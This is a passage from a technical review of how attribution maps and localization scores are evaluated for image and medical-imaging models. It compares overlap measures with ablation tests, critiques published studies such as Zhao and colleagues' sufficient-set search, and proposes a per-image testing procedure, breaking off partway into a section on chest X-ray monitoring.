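- The proof requires a baseline outside the range of changes in question. It therefore does not cover the question of what happens when the baseline value itself replaces a feature.
- An analyst can still change the input many times and record the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. On three collections of small images, they changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attribution scores showed which changes mattered. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing, but so did the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. The experiment did not include whole objects, and single pixels are a hard case because changing one rarely has much effect.

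Querying the model directly works but can take many runs. In one example, an analyst tests whether changing ten pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false positives. Replacing a whole region takes far fewer runs because it tests one specific change instead of every small change in a range.

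### Overlap and dependence in heart ultrasound

In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (July 2026), Han and Kim directly compare overlap with dependence in models that estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. These models predict a number from ultrasound video rather than classify images, but the method of comparing a map with an expert's outline is the same.

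Han and Kim trained a transformer, VideoMAE, and a convolutional network, R(2+1)D, on 32-frame clips from the same public collection of 10,030 recordings. They divided every frame into a 7-by-7 grid, marked the cells covered by the expert's tracing of the ventricle, and kept roughly the top 30% of each attribution map as the attended region. Their overlap score is the precision of that region.

Putting random maps through the same steps gave a chance level of 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill a smaller part of the grid. VideoMAE's overlap was 3.55 times chance and R(2+1)D's was 4.20 times chance, which is 18% higher. These multiples call for some caution because three versions of VideoMAE had overlaps between 0.46 and 0.52, and their average is only 3.0 times 0.164. The figure of 3.55 therefore implies a lower chance level of about 0.14 for that model.

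To measure dependence, Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in all 32 frames with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the ultrasound picture. This removes the ventricle's structure without leaving a black patch the model might react to. As a control, they replaced the same number of cells outside both the ventricle and the attended region. Replacing the ventricle changed VideoMAE's prediction twice as much as replacing the control cells did, and R(2+1)D's six times as much. By this measure, R(2+1)D depended on the ventricle three times as much as VideoMAE did, while the models' overlap differed by 18%.

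If a model depends little on the ventricle, it could be using something outside the expert's tracing that the map has found. To test this, Han and Kim also replaced the part of the attended region outside the ventricle. This gives four groups of cases: only replacing the ventricle changed the prediction, only replacing the rest of the attended region did, each replacement did, or neither did. The second group contains only 20 of 600 cases for VideoMAE (3.3%) and 60 of 1,255 for R(2+1)D (4.8%), so anatomy missing from the tracings explains few of the failures. Much larger shares of cases fell into the group where neither replacement changed the prediction.

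| | VideoMAE, adults | R(2+1)D, adults | R(2+1)D, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, as a multiple of chance | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.71 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, as a multiple of the control | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Cases in which neither replacement moved the prediction | 62% | 13% | 17% |
| Overlap in those cases, as a multiple of chance | 3.39 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| Area under the curve for predicting dependence from overlap | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

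In the 62% of VideoMAE cases where neither replacement had an effect, the maps still overlapped the ventricle at 3.39 times chance, almost as much as across all cases. A reader of those maps would have concluded that the model used the right anatomy.

The area under the curve measures how well overlap identifies the cases in which the model depends on the ventricle. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with high dependence has higher overlap than a randomly chosen case with low dependence, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Overlap was of almost no use for predicting dependence in individual cases for VideoMAE (0.52), and was a weak predictor for R(2+1)D (0.67).

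Han and Kim conclude that overlap above chance ranks models correctly but does not show how far apart they are. Their results for children cast doubt on the ranking too, because R(2+1)D had a higher overlap on children than on adults but depended less on the ventricle. In the adult comparison, the maps for VideoMAE and R(2+1)D came from different attribution methods, so the difference in overlap may partly reflect the methods rather than the models. This problem does not affect the factor of three, because replacing the ventricle does not use a map.

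The random choice of pixels adds noise to each measurement. Han and Kim therefore repeated the replacements in two independent batches and estimated the reliability, the share of the variation between cases that is not noise, at between 0.90 and 0.98. They also recommend the area under the curve because it varied much less than overlap when they retrained VideoMAE with different random starting points. This is weaker support than it seems, because all three values of the area were close to 0.51, and a score unrelated to dependence would stay near 0.5 however often the model was retrained.

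The result changed when Han and Kim replaced the ventricle only in the two frames that the expert had traced. VideoMAE's prediction then moved by 0.0173 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0182 for the control, and neither replacement had an effect in 95% of cases. The model could still estimate the answer from the 30 intact frames, so a researcher who ran only this version would have wrongly concluded that it did not use the ventricle. A single image can also contain other evidence for the same answer, such as a second coffee mug.

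### Objections to ablation

Ablation avoids the doubts about whether the attribution map is accurate, but the network may react to whatever fills the altered part of the image instead of to the missing evidence. FocaLogic's search may have the same problem.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen measured how much the fill matters. They used a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion, and tested the attribution methods on 116 scans. For each scan, they removed patches in the order of the map's scores, 5% at a time, and recorded the model's confidence. The area under the confidence curve is small if confidence drops early, which should happen when the map ranks the important patches first.

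They compared four ways of removing a patch. Three fill it with a fixed value: extreme black, extreme white or the scan's own minimum intensity. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the pixels unchanged and excludes the patch from the transformer's calculations. The table shows the area for a random order and four of the explanation methods. Gradient attention rollout is attention rollout weighted by gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients.

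| Order of removal | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With the black fill, no method was clearly better than removing patches at random, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. With attention masking, the same HiResCAM maps were clearly better than random. The black patches probably disrupt the network so much that the order of removal hardly matters. An analyst who used only the black fill might wrongly conclude that none of the maps is faithful.

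Poolpol and colleagues report that the ranking of the methods depends on the fill, and that with fixed fills the methods perform much like random removal. The second claim fits the black fill best, because the two leading methods, gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM, were well ahead of random removal with the white and minimum-intensity fills. Gradient attention rollout ranked first with the black fill, Grad-CAM ranked first with the white and minimum-intensity fills, and the two tied with attention masking. Their confidence intervals overlap in every case, so there is stronger evidence that the fill changes the gap between the maps and random removal than that it changes which method ranks first. The model was only 57% accurate, and the results may differ for a better one.

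Attention masking avoids artificial pixels but works only with transformers. For other networks, the practical remedy is to repeat the test with a second fill. *AnswerMap* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, used both grey and blur on a test about text in photographs. Greying out the eight highest-scoring of 64 cells changed 53.4% of previously correct answers, compared with 8.2% for eight random cells. With blur, the figures were 54.0% and 8.7%. The fill made almost no difference, so it is much less likely that the grey patches themselves caused the effect.

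A better fill cannot solve the separate problem of redundancy. In the photograph where either of two coffee mugs is enough for the label, testing one region at a time would suggest that the model uses neither mug. If the analyst instead removes the left mug and then the right one as well, the label changes at the second step, and the right mug gets all the credit. Reversing the order gives the credit to the left mug. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to tests that remove features one after another.

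Averaging over both orders gives each mug half of the credit. This is the idea behind the Shapley value, which SHAP approximates. However, the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of regions. The analyst also can't tell from a value of one half whether the mugs are interchangeable or each contributes half of the evidence. To distinguish these cases, the analyst can remove both mugs together and compare the result with the two single removals.

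Curves that remove patches in the order of the map's scores are also limited because, as Han and Kim point out, the order comes from the map they are supposed to test. Replacing the region in the evidence mask does not depend on any map, so its effect can serve as an independent reference.

Even a well-designed replacement only shows how the output responds to the input. Han and Kim note that a model might get the same information from the heart muscle around the ventricle. Their test would then count the ventricle as unused, even though the model may process it whenever it is visible.

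### Sufficient regions and necessary regions

A region is sufficient if the model keeps its prediction when everything else is removed, and necessary if the prediction changes when only that region is removed. Each of the two mugs is sufficient, but neither is necessary. If a model outputs "bicycle" only when both a saddle and handlebars are present, each part is necessary, but neither is sufficient.

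FocaLogic's search avoids the central problem with attribution maps, which can highlight the vehicle when the model is using the snow. The search runs the classifier on every reduced picture, so a minimal sufficient set is certain to preserve the label under the chosen fill. It can return the vehicle alone only if the vehicle is enough for the label.

This last condition limits what the search establishes. The model may rely mainly on the snow in the intact photograph but still recognise the vehicle when everything else is removed. The search would then return the vehicle as one of its sets, with perfect precision. If the snow alone is also enough to produce the label, it should appear as another set, but a pruned search may miss it. If the snow only raises the model's confidence from 60% to 95%, it may not appear in any set, because the search checks only the label.

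Zhao and colleagues call all the regions in a final set indispensable to the model's decision. This is true in the reduced picture, because the search has already removed every alternative. But removing one of these regions from the intact picture may have no effect, unless the region belongs to every set from an unpruned search, as region 1 does in the seven-region example.

The sets can still suggest which removals to test in the intact picture. In the example, they were {1, 2, 3, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 6} and {1, 4}. Removing region 4 should leave the label unchanged, because the first two sets do not contain it. Removing regions 2 and 4 together should change the label, because every set contains at least one of them. Each prediction takes one run of the classifier to check. If the label stays the same without regions 2 and 4, the model is basing its decision on something the search did not find.

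The objection that altered images look unnatural applies more strongly to results about sufficiency than to those about necessity. A test of sufficiency replaces everything outside the sufficient set, often more than three quarters of the image, while a test of necessity usually replaces a smaller part.

### A procedure for each image

Han and Kim's design also works for image classifiers, with some additions to address the problems above. The analyst needs the evidence mask, the attended region and the classifier's score for the predicted class. The score is better taken before it is converted to a probability, because a probability near 100% can barely change even when the evidence for the class is much weaker.

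1. Record the score for the intact image.
2. Replace the evidence and record how far the score moves.
3. Restore the evidence, replace the part of the attended region outside it, and record the movement again.
4. For each of these replacements, replace a control region of equal area that lies outside both the evidence and the attended region. It should also have a similar shape, since one compact block may disrupt an image more than scattered cells do.
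5. Repeat the replacements with several random draws and at least two fills, and average the results separately for each fill.
6. Subtract the control's movement from the movement for the matching region, and count the region as having moved the output if the difference exceeds a fixed cut-off.

The analyst can derive the cut-off from the control regions. Replacing two control regions in each image and comparing how much each replacement changes the model's output shows how much the changes can differ when neither region is of interest. A cut-off above 95% of these differences keeps the false positive rate at about 5%. The result puts each image in one of four groups.

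| Replacing the evidence moved the output | Replacing the attended region outside it moved the output | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model depends on the evidence, and the rest of the attended region has little effect |
| Yes | Yes | The model depends on the evidence and on something outside the mask |
| No | Yes | The model depends on a feature that the map found, which may be a shortcut or fair evidence missing from the mask |
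| No | No | The model uses something that neither the map nor the mask contains, or it has redundant evidence |

The snowmobile photograph's group depends on which map is used. With the map of the snow, replacing the vehicle doesn't change the output but replacing the attended region does, so the image belongs in the third group. With the map of the vehicle, almost the whole attended region lies inside the mask. Neither replacement changes the output, so the image belongs in the fourth group despite its precision of 0.90.

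Images in the fourth group need one more test, in which the analyst replaces the evidence and the rest of the attended region together. If the output changes more than it does for a control of the same total area, the model could probably use either part in place of the other. If the output still does not change, the analyst can replace the rest of the image in large blocks to look for what the model uses. It may also be that no replacement changes the output, for example because the classifier gives the same label to a blank picture.

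The procedure takes 24 runs per image in addition to the run on the intact image, with three draws, two fills, two replacements and a control for each. Results for the whole dataset should include the share of images in each group and the average precision within each group. The area under the curve shows whether precision predicts dependence on the evidence. These figures are also useful after training that raises overlap, which can improve the score without clearly improving faithfulness.

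If the two fills put many images in different groups, the analyst should report both sets of results. Testing the fills on a classifier with planted evidence can show which is more trustworthy. When the planted feature is the only one that predicts the label, replacing it should change the output in nearly every image that contains it. A fill that doesn't do this is also unsuitable for the real classifier.

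## Reading the three measures together

Zhao and colleagues combine precision, recall and focus divergence to describe five types of model behaviour.

| Type | Precision | Recall | Focus divergence | What the model relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | High | High | Low | The whole object |
| Compositional | High | Low | High | Any of several parts of the object |
| Narrow | High | Low | Low | The same small part each time |
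| Distracted | Low | High | Usually high | The object and a good deal besides |
| Misled | Low | Low | Not specified | Mostly the wrong regions |

A dog classifier is compositional if the face, the tail or the legs alone would be enough for it to label an image "dog", and narrow if only the face would be.

No type combines high precision, high recall and high focus divergence, because high recall keeps divergence low. Suppose every minimal sufficient set lies inside the mask, the mask covers a share g of the picture, and average recall is r. Let p be the share of sets that contain a given region. The area-weighted average of p inside the mask is then r, so focus divergence is at most g × r(1 − r). If the mask covers 0.30 of the picture, this limit is 0.027 at a recall of 0.9 and 0.075 at a recall of 0.5. Whether a focus divergence of 0.025 is high therefore depends on the recall and the size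 of the mask.

### Setting the cut-offs

Zhao and colleagues give no numbers for "high" and "low". An analyst can set them from two reference points, measured on the same pictures with the same segmentation. The first is the chance level, found by scoring random combinations of segments with the same area. The second is the score of a model that ablation has already shown to depend on the object.

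For precision, the analyst can compute where the model's score falls between chance and the reference as (score − chance) / (reference − chance). With a reference of 0.80 and a chance level of 0.40, a precision of 0.72 is 80% of the way from chance to the reference. If chance is 0.65, the same precision is less than half of the way. The analyst might call the top third of this range high and the bottom third low, and leave the middle unclassified. These cutoffs are a convention, so the analyst should fix them before anyone sees the scores.

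Precision and recall have the same ratio to chance, so it is more useful to compare recall directly with the reference model's recall. Focus divergence is also more useful when compared directly with the reference model's.

A model's type means little if a small change in the cut-offs would change it. Han and Kim ran a similar check on their heart models by moving the cut-off for counting a case as dependent on the ventricle from the 50th to the 80th percentile. Overlap remained an equally poor predictor of dependence.

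### Biased training, noise and attack

Zhao and colleagues tested ResNet18 under four conditions. The last column is recall divided by precision, which gives the size of the attended region relative to the mask. This ratio is exact for one region in one picture but approximate for averages.

| Condition | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Focus divergence | Region size relative to mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
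| Ordinary | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.9 |
| Biased training | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.4 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| Targeted attack | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 1.6 |

For the biased condition, they trained a network on ten classes. Seven came from ImageNet, and an image generator produced the training pictures for the other three. In those pictures, the acoustic guitars were green, the coffee mugs stood against pure red, and the soccer balls appeared with a player. The test pictures showed guitars against a green-toned background, mugs in settings such as a basket or grass, and balls on a sports field.

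Zhao and colleagues conclude that the bias shifted the network towards irrelevant content. Precision dropped sharply, from 0.72 to 0.18, but the planted bias is only one of several differences between the two networks. The ordinary network was trained on all of ImageNet, while the biased one was trained on ten classes, three of them artificial.

If the average covers all ten classes equally, the planted bias alone cannot explain the drop. Even if precision were zero for all three biased classes, the other seven would have to average only 0.26 for the overall average to be 0.18, so something else must have lowered their precision too. If the average covers only the three biased classes, the two rows cover different sets of classes.

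The red background and the player are also missing from the test prompts, so the network can hardly have relied on them there. Only the guitar pictures kept the cue, with the green moved from the object to the background. A fairer comparison would use a network trained on unbiased pictures of the same ten classes and give results for each class.

Zhao and colleagues added as much random noise to each picture as they could without changing its label, so accuracy stayed at 0.83. They interpret the lower precision and higher recall as a sign of distraction. But this procedure leaves each picture close to the point where the label changes, so the search can remove fewer regions before stopping. The larger sets that remain would raise recall and usually lower precision, even if the network gave the background no more weight than before. Comparing noisy and clean pictures with similar confidence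 would help separate these explanations.

The attack made small changes to each picture so that the network would assign it to a chosen class from an unrelated category, such as labelling an animal as a vehicle. It succeeded 92.5% of the time. Because recall stayed at 0.69, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the attack distracts the network without moving its focus off the object.

When an attack changes the label a network gives a picture, high recall doesn't show that the network still recognises the true class. The mask marks the true class, but the search looks for regions that preserve the wrong label. If a picture of a dog is now labelled "airliner", a recall of 0.69 shows only that the search kept much of the dog to preserve "airliner". Attacks of this kind usually alter pixels across the whole picture, so evidence for the wrong class may be everywhere, including on the dog. A large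 region would then cover much of the mask by chance. If the attack were confined to a known patch, that patch could serve as the mask for the wrong label.

None of the four rows has a chance level. Without one, a precision of 0.18 could mean either that the network avoids the object or that the regions it relies on are unrelated to the object. Scattered random pixels would score 0.18 if the objects filled 18% of the frame, as they do on average in ImageNet-S.

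### Precision and accuracy in five models

To compare models, Zhao and colleagues drew one picture at random from each ImageNet class.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Focus divergence | Region size relative to mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L16 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| ResNet18 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.9 |
| CLIP-L14 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.9 |
| CLIP-B16 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
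| CLIP-B32 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 1.1 |

They report that precision rises with accuracy and take this as a sign that finding the right regions is essential for correct classification. The correlation is 0.90, but with only five models its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.99. Three of the five are versions of CLIP, which matches pictures to class names without training on ImageNet's labels. ResNet18 and ViT-L16 have the same precision although their accuracies differ by 11 percentage points, and CLIP-B16 and CLIP-L14 have the same precision although their accuracies differ by 6 points. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect the difference in training between the CLIP models and the other two.

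Zhao and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the scores. Because precision lies between 0 and 1, the margin of error for an average over 1,000 pictures is at most about 0.03. Differences of 0.10 are therefore unlikely to be sampling error, but a difference of 0.05 between two models needs a paired test.

A much larger comparison found the opposite trend. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) compared gradient maps from 84 networks with maps from an online game called ClickMe. In the game, a person reveals the parts of a picture that seem most useful for recognising the object, and a network tries to name it. Each network's score was the correlation between its gradient maps and the ClickMe maps, divided by the agreement between people.

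The best match was DenseNet121, at 38% of human agreement. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the match worsened as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt was the most accurate, at 85.8%, but its match was only 22%, the same as for a network with 63% accuracy. The average of all the human maps, a control that ignores the individual picture, did better than half of the networks. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, a 2025 follow-up, reaches the same conclusion about larger networks.

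Fel and colleagues used gradients and human clicks instead of a search and object outlines, so their results do not refute the pattern in the five models, but they make it risky to assume that the pattern holds for others. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of audio models, also found no link between grounding and accuracy across models. The five models it tested put 26% to 31% of their attribution on the relevant sounds, while their accuracy ranged from 55% to 78%. Grounding and accuracy were linked within individual models, however, so it would be worth comparing FocaLogic's precision for correct and incorrect answers from a single model.

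The accuracies are surprisingly high. ResNet18 reached 83%, whereas *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) lists 77.6% for the larger ResNet-50 on the standard ImageNet test. ViT-L16's 94% is well above the best of the 84 networks. The sampling error for 1,000 pictures is only about two points, so the pictures were probably easier than usual, or the networks had seen some of them in training. Zhao and colleagues do not say which part of ImageNet the pictures came from. If they came from the training set, the precision scores may not hold for new pictures.

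Zhao and colleagues also link ViT-L16's high focus divergence to its use of attention. But the three CLIP models are transformers too, and their focus divergence is only 0.05 or 0.06. Because the values are rounded to two decimals, the actual difference between 0.04 and 0.05 could be close to zero.

The search by Jiang and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. Newer training raised ResNet-50's average from 6.8 sufficient sets per picture to between 9.5 and 11.0. The four transformers trained without imitating a convolutional network averaged 7.2 to 9.0. This suggests that training could matter as much as attention, although the counts do not measure focus divergence.

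### Fifty epochs of training

When Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet18 on full ImageNet for 50 epochs (passes through the training images), recall was high from the start, but the regions the network relied on only gradually concentrated on the object. They interpret this as the network learning where to look.

Part of the change could instead come from the network predicting more labels correctly. An untrained network gets most labels wrong, and the search then finds a region that preserves the wrong label, while the mask marks the region for the correct one. As accuracy rises, more scores compare a region with the mask for the same class. Scoring only pictures that the network classifies correctly at every stage from some early epoch onwards would remove this effect.

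In the same experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared full ImageNet training with training on ten classes, and tested both networks on those ten. The ten-class network had higher accuracy but lower precision and recall, and its focus divergence rose steadily. They conclude that narrow training makes a network more distracted, because in a simple task the background may be enough to tell the classes apart. However, their own table suggests that a network with lower precision and lower recall is "misled", and focus divergence alone does not show distraction.

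The number of possible labels may also affect the search. In the ten-class network, "goose" has to outscore only nine other labels, including bee, banana and payphone. In the full network, it also has to outscore many other birds. With the ten-class network, the search can therefore remove more of the picture before the label changes, and smaller sets tend to lower recall and leave room for more alternative sets. An analyst can test this by restricting the full network to the same ten labels and repeating the search.

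The paper also describes the ten classes as the same ones used in the bias experiment, where three of them had generated training pictures. If the ten-class network learned from those pictures, the comparison mixes the effect of having few classes with the effect of the planted bias.

The general finding does have independent support. Xiao and colleagues grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, vehicle and fish, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random one. A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes was 14.3 percentage points less accurate with random-class backgrounds than with same-class ones. The gap was 6.0 points for a ResNet-50 trained on full ImageNet.

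The cause is less clear. When Xiao and colleagues trained networks on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones, the loss shrank by only 2.3 points. Using 16 times as many training pictures made no noticeable difference. Xiao and colleagues leave the question open, so Zhao and colleagues' explanation remains a hypothesis.

### High precision with low recall

Suppose a dog classifier has a precision of 0.92, a recall of 0.30 and a focus divergence of 0.01. Zhao and colleagues would call this classifier narrow and warn that it may be unstable in complex scenes.

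The low recall may only mean that the classifier can recognize a dog from one part, such as its face. Human players of ClickMe mostly revealed the faces of animals and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, so their choices would also have low recall against an outline of the whole object.

Alternatively, the model may rely on a small pattern that lies on the dog but means nothing to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for the fewest pixels that keep a network confident. On ImageNet, an average of 9% of an image's pixels was enough for 90% confidence, and many of these pixels lay near the image's border.

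In one study, researchers kept only 5% of the pixels in each picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and trained new networks on the reduced pictures. A ResNet20 reached 92.5% accuracy on test pictures reduced in the same way, as high as with full pictures, while people recognised only 19% of the reduced pictures. The remaining pixels therefore carry information about the labels in this collection, but pictures from another source may not contain that information.

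Misclassified CIFAR-10 pictures also had smaller sets than correctly classified ones in each of three networks. Carter and colleagues draw no conclusions from set size about how models compare. Their sets consist of single pixels, which can form meaningless patterns more easily than whole segments can.

Two checks help an analyst tell a useful part from a fragile pattern. The first is to show the part alone to people and to an independently trained network, with random parts of the same size as a control. When Carter and colleagues gave a second ResNet18 the pixels chosen for the first, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 25.8%. The second is to measure the classifier's accuracy on pictures in which the part is naturally hidden, such as dogs facing away.

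If people and the second network recognise the dog from the part, and the classifier still works on dogs facing away, low recall is little cause for concern. If they recognise the dog but the classifier fails on dogs facing away, the classifier relies too heavily on a legitimate part. If only the original classifier recognises the dog from the part, the pattern it uses is probably fragile.

### Low precision with high recall

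Suppose a boat classifier has a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.90. Its region is about 2.6 times as large as the mask and includes most of the boat and a lot of water. The scores fit the distracted type, and the model may depend on the water.

But the segmentation may have joined the hull to its reflection, so the search had to keep both. The mask may cover only one of two boats. The model may also have little confidence in the intact picture, as in the noise experiment, so that removing almost anything changes the label. Checking the segments, the masks and the model's confidence for a few dozen pictures takes little time and may show which of these explanations applies.

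If those look sound, the next check is to swap the background, as Xiao and colleagues did. Pasting an object onto a new background leaves rough edges and removes the original scene, so the analyst needs one version with a background from another picture of the same class and one with a background from a random class. For the ResNet-50 trained on full ImageNet, accuracy was 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random-class ones. Comparing the two swapped versions supports attributing a loss of 6.0 points to misleading backgrounds, whereas comparing only the original pictures with the random-class version would have put that loss at 19.9 points.

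For the boats, clearly lower accuracy with random backgrounds than with same-class backgrounds would confirm that the model uses the water. If accuracy drops equally with both, the model is probably sensitive to the editing, and the search may have kept the water for the same reason. If accuracy hardly drops with either, the model can recognize the boats without the water, and the low precision more likely comes from the search or the mask.

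A confirmed dependence on background may still be acceptable. Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone and also more robust when the background was misleading. A model can therefore learn to use the background and still classify by the object when the two conflict.

### A good average with zeros inside it

An average precision of 0.72 could mean that every picture scores about 0.72, or that 80% of pictures score 0.90 and the rest score zero. Zhao and colleagues report only averages. They also tested only one picture per class, so their results cannot show whether a class fails consistently. A class with zero precision in its only picture would lower the overall average by less than 0.001.

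Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, show how to find such groups. They collected object outlines for about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes and sorted the pictures by how much higher the Grad-CAM score was on the object than on the background. The lowest-ranked pictures included ships for which the Grad-CAM map highlighted water and coasts, and birds for which it highlighted twigs and branches.

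They also added noise to the object and the background separately, which tests the models without a map. Their measure, relative foreground sensitivity, is the accuracy with a noisy background minus the accuracy with a noisy object, divided by the largest difference possible for the same average accuracy. If accuracy is 0.90 with a noisy background and 0.70 with a noisy object, the average is 0.80, the largest possible difference is 0.40 and the result is 0.50. Ships and birds scored low across models, which supports the evidence from the maps.

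Averaging over all classes hid much of this. The average overlap between Grad-CAM maps and object outlines was similar across models, although the noise test found large differences between the models. Overlap varied much more between classes than between models. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that the class matters when judging how much a model relies on backgrounds.

When a group of pictures has zero precision, the analyst should check the masks before concluding that the model relies on the wrong regions. An automatic mask produces a precision of exactly zero when it outlines the wrong object, such as the loading crane in a picture labelled "crane" for the bird. A very small object may also have been merged into the combined region of tiny segments. Misclassified pictures need a separate group, because their regions preserve a different label from the one the mask represents.

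If the zeros remain after these corrections, the next check is ablation. For ships, it would confirm the shortcut if replacing the water changes the label but replacing the ship does not. If only replacing the ship changes the label, the model depends on the ship and the extracted region is wrong.

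## Using the scores to approve, monitor or retrain a classifier

An analyst can use localization scores to help decide whether to approve a classifier, trust its predictions in use, or retrain it. Approval requires evidence that the model depends on the right regions. Monitoring requires a score that separates right predictions from wrong ones without labels. Retraining requires at least one test that is independent of the training target.

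### Approval: the pathology benchmark

The July 2026 pathology study that found nearly flat attention maps also shows how far precision and recall can support approval. Zhang and colleagues scored ten models that answer questions about tissue images. These models write text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, but a hospital considering one would still want to know whether its answers come from the image.

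The test has 500 images, each with a phrase naming a structure and a box around that structure. The boxes came from an existing dataset. Two pathologists reviewed 2,467 candidates for the test and removed 970 because the box was inaccurate. For each remaining image, the researchers asked the model to locate the structure, combined the attention from the phrase's words to the image patches, and kept the 20% of pixels with the highest values.

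The table shows four general models, each followed by a version with further training in pathology. The first three columns cover the larger part of the test, which has 380 images. The last two show accuracy on separate multiple-choice questions, first with the correct image and then with an image from a different part of the question set. Guessing would give 23.4% accuracy on these questions.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union | Accuracy, correct image | Accuracy, wrong image |
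|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.7% | 51.6% | 17.6% | 37.0% | 32.6% |
| Quilt-LLaVA | 18.3% | 35.7% | 12.4% | 42.0% | 34.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22.2% | 49.6% | 16.4% | 36.3% | 33.3% |
| PathGen-LLaVA | 24.3% | 53.9% | 17.5% | 62.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.7% | 48.8% | 14.9% | 48.6% | 36.6% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 22.4% | 51.9% | 16.8% | 57.5% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.4% | 71.6% | 23.3% | 51.6% | 34.2% |
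| Patho-R1-7B | 23.1% | 55.9% | 17.4% | 63.1% | 43.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the low precision and higher recall that attention often overlaps the right region but also covers large irrelevant areas. Much of this pattern comes from the extraction settings. The median box fills 4.8% of the image, so an attention region fixed at 20% of the image can reach a precision of at most 24% for a box of that size, even if it covers the whole box.

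The highest possible precision is lower in the smaller part of the test, where Qwen3-VL-8B had a recall of 80.3% and a precision of 10.1%. Those figures imply that boxes cover about 2.5% of the image on average, with more weight given to images with high recall. The highest possible precision for a box of that size is about 13%, so 10.1% is close to the maximum.

Recall is 3.6 times the simple chance level of 20% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.8 times for Quilt-LLaVA. Zhang and colleagues do not report a chance level or a control region at the centre of the image. They varied the share of pixels kept from 5% to 40%, and the six models they checked stayed in the same order.

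The wrong-image test shows more directly whether a model depends on the image. PathGen-LLaVA lost only 6.3 percentage points when it received an unrelated image, so it can answer most of these questions from the wording alone. Patho-R1-7B had much lower recall than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model it came from, but lost slightly more points on this test (19.5 versus 17.4).

The result here also depends on what replaces the original image. With a blank image, Patho-R1-7B lost 15.3 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 21.2, which reverses the order. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that training in pathology can raise accuracy without a matching increase in how much the model uses the image. The blank-image results support this for Patho-R1-7B. But with replacement images from a different part of the question set, all four specialised models lost 1.4 to 3.3 points more than their general versions.

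These results would justify refusing to approve any of the models on accuracy alone, but not choosing Qwen2.5-VL-7B over Patho-R1-7B for its higher precision and recall. The attention maps came from asking the models to locate a structure, while the answers came from different questions, mostly about different images, so the maps do not show which region led to any of the answers. Zhang and colleagues also note that earlier training with boxes gives some models an advantage in this test, and they base their conclusions on comparisons within pairs.

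An analyst deciding whether to approve a classifier should investigate a low localization score and accept a high one only if an ablation result supports it. In the heart ultrasound study, maps overlapped the ventricle well above chance even in cases where replacing the ventricle in the image did not change the prediction. The analyst should run the ablation on images from the setting where the classifier will be used and report the results for each class that matters to the decision.

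### Monitoring: chest X-rays at a new hospital

Once a classifier is in use, nobody has marked the evidence in new images or checked which predictions are wrong. Hospitals often show an attribution map beside each prediction, hoping a doctor will notice when the model has used the wrong region. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tests whether such maps help detect errors.

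The researchers trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a transformer, ViT-B/16, on the ChestX-ray14 dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested both models on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, one for each combination of an X-ray and one of 12 findings.

Their score, anatomical enrichment, is mass precision divided by its simple chance level:

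Enrichment = (share of the map's score inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the chest region covers)

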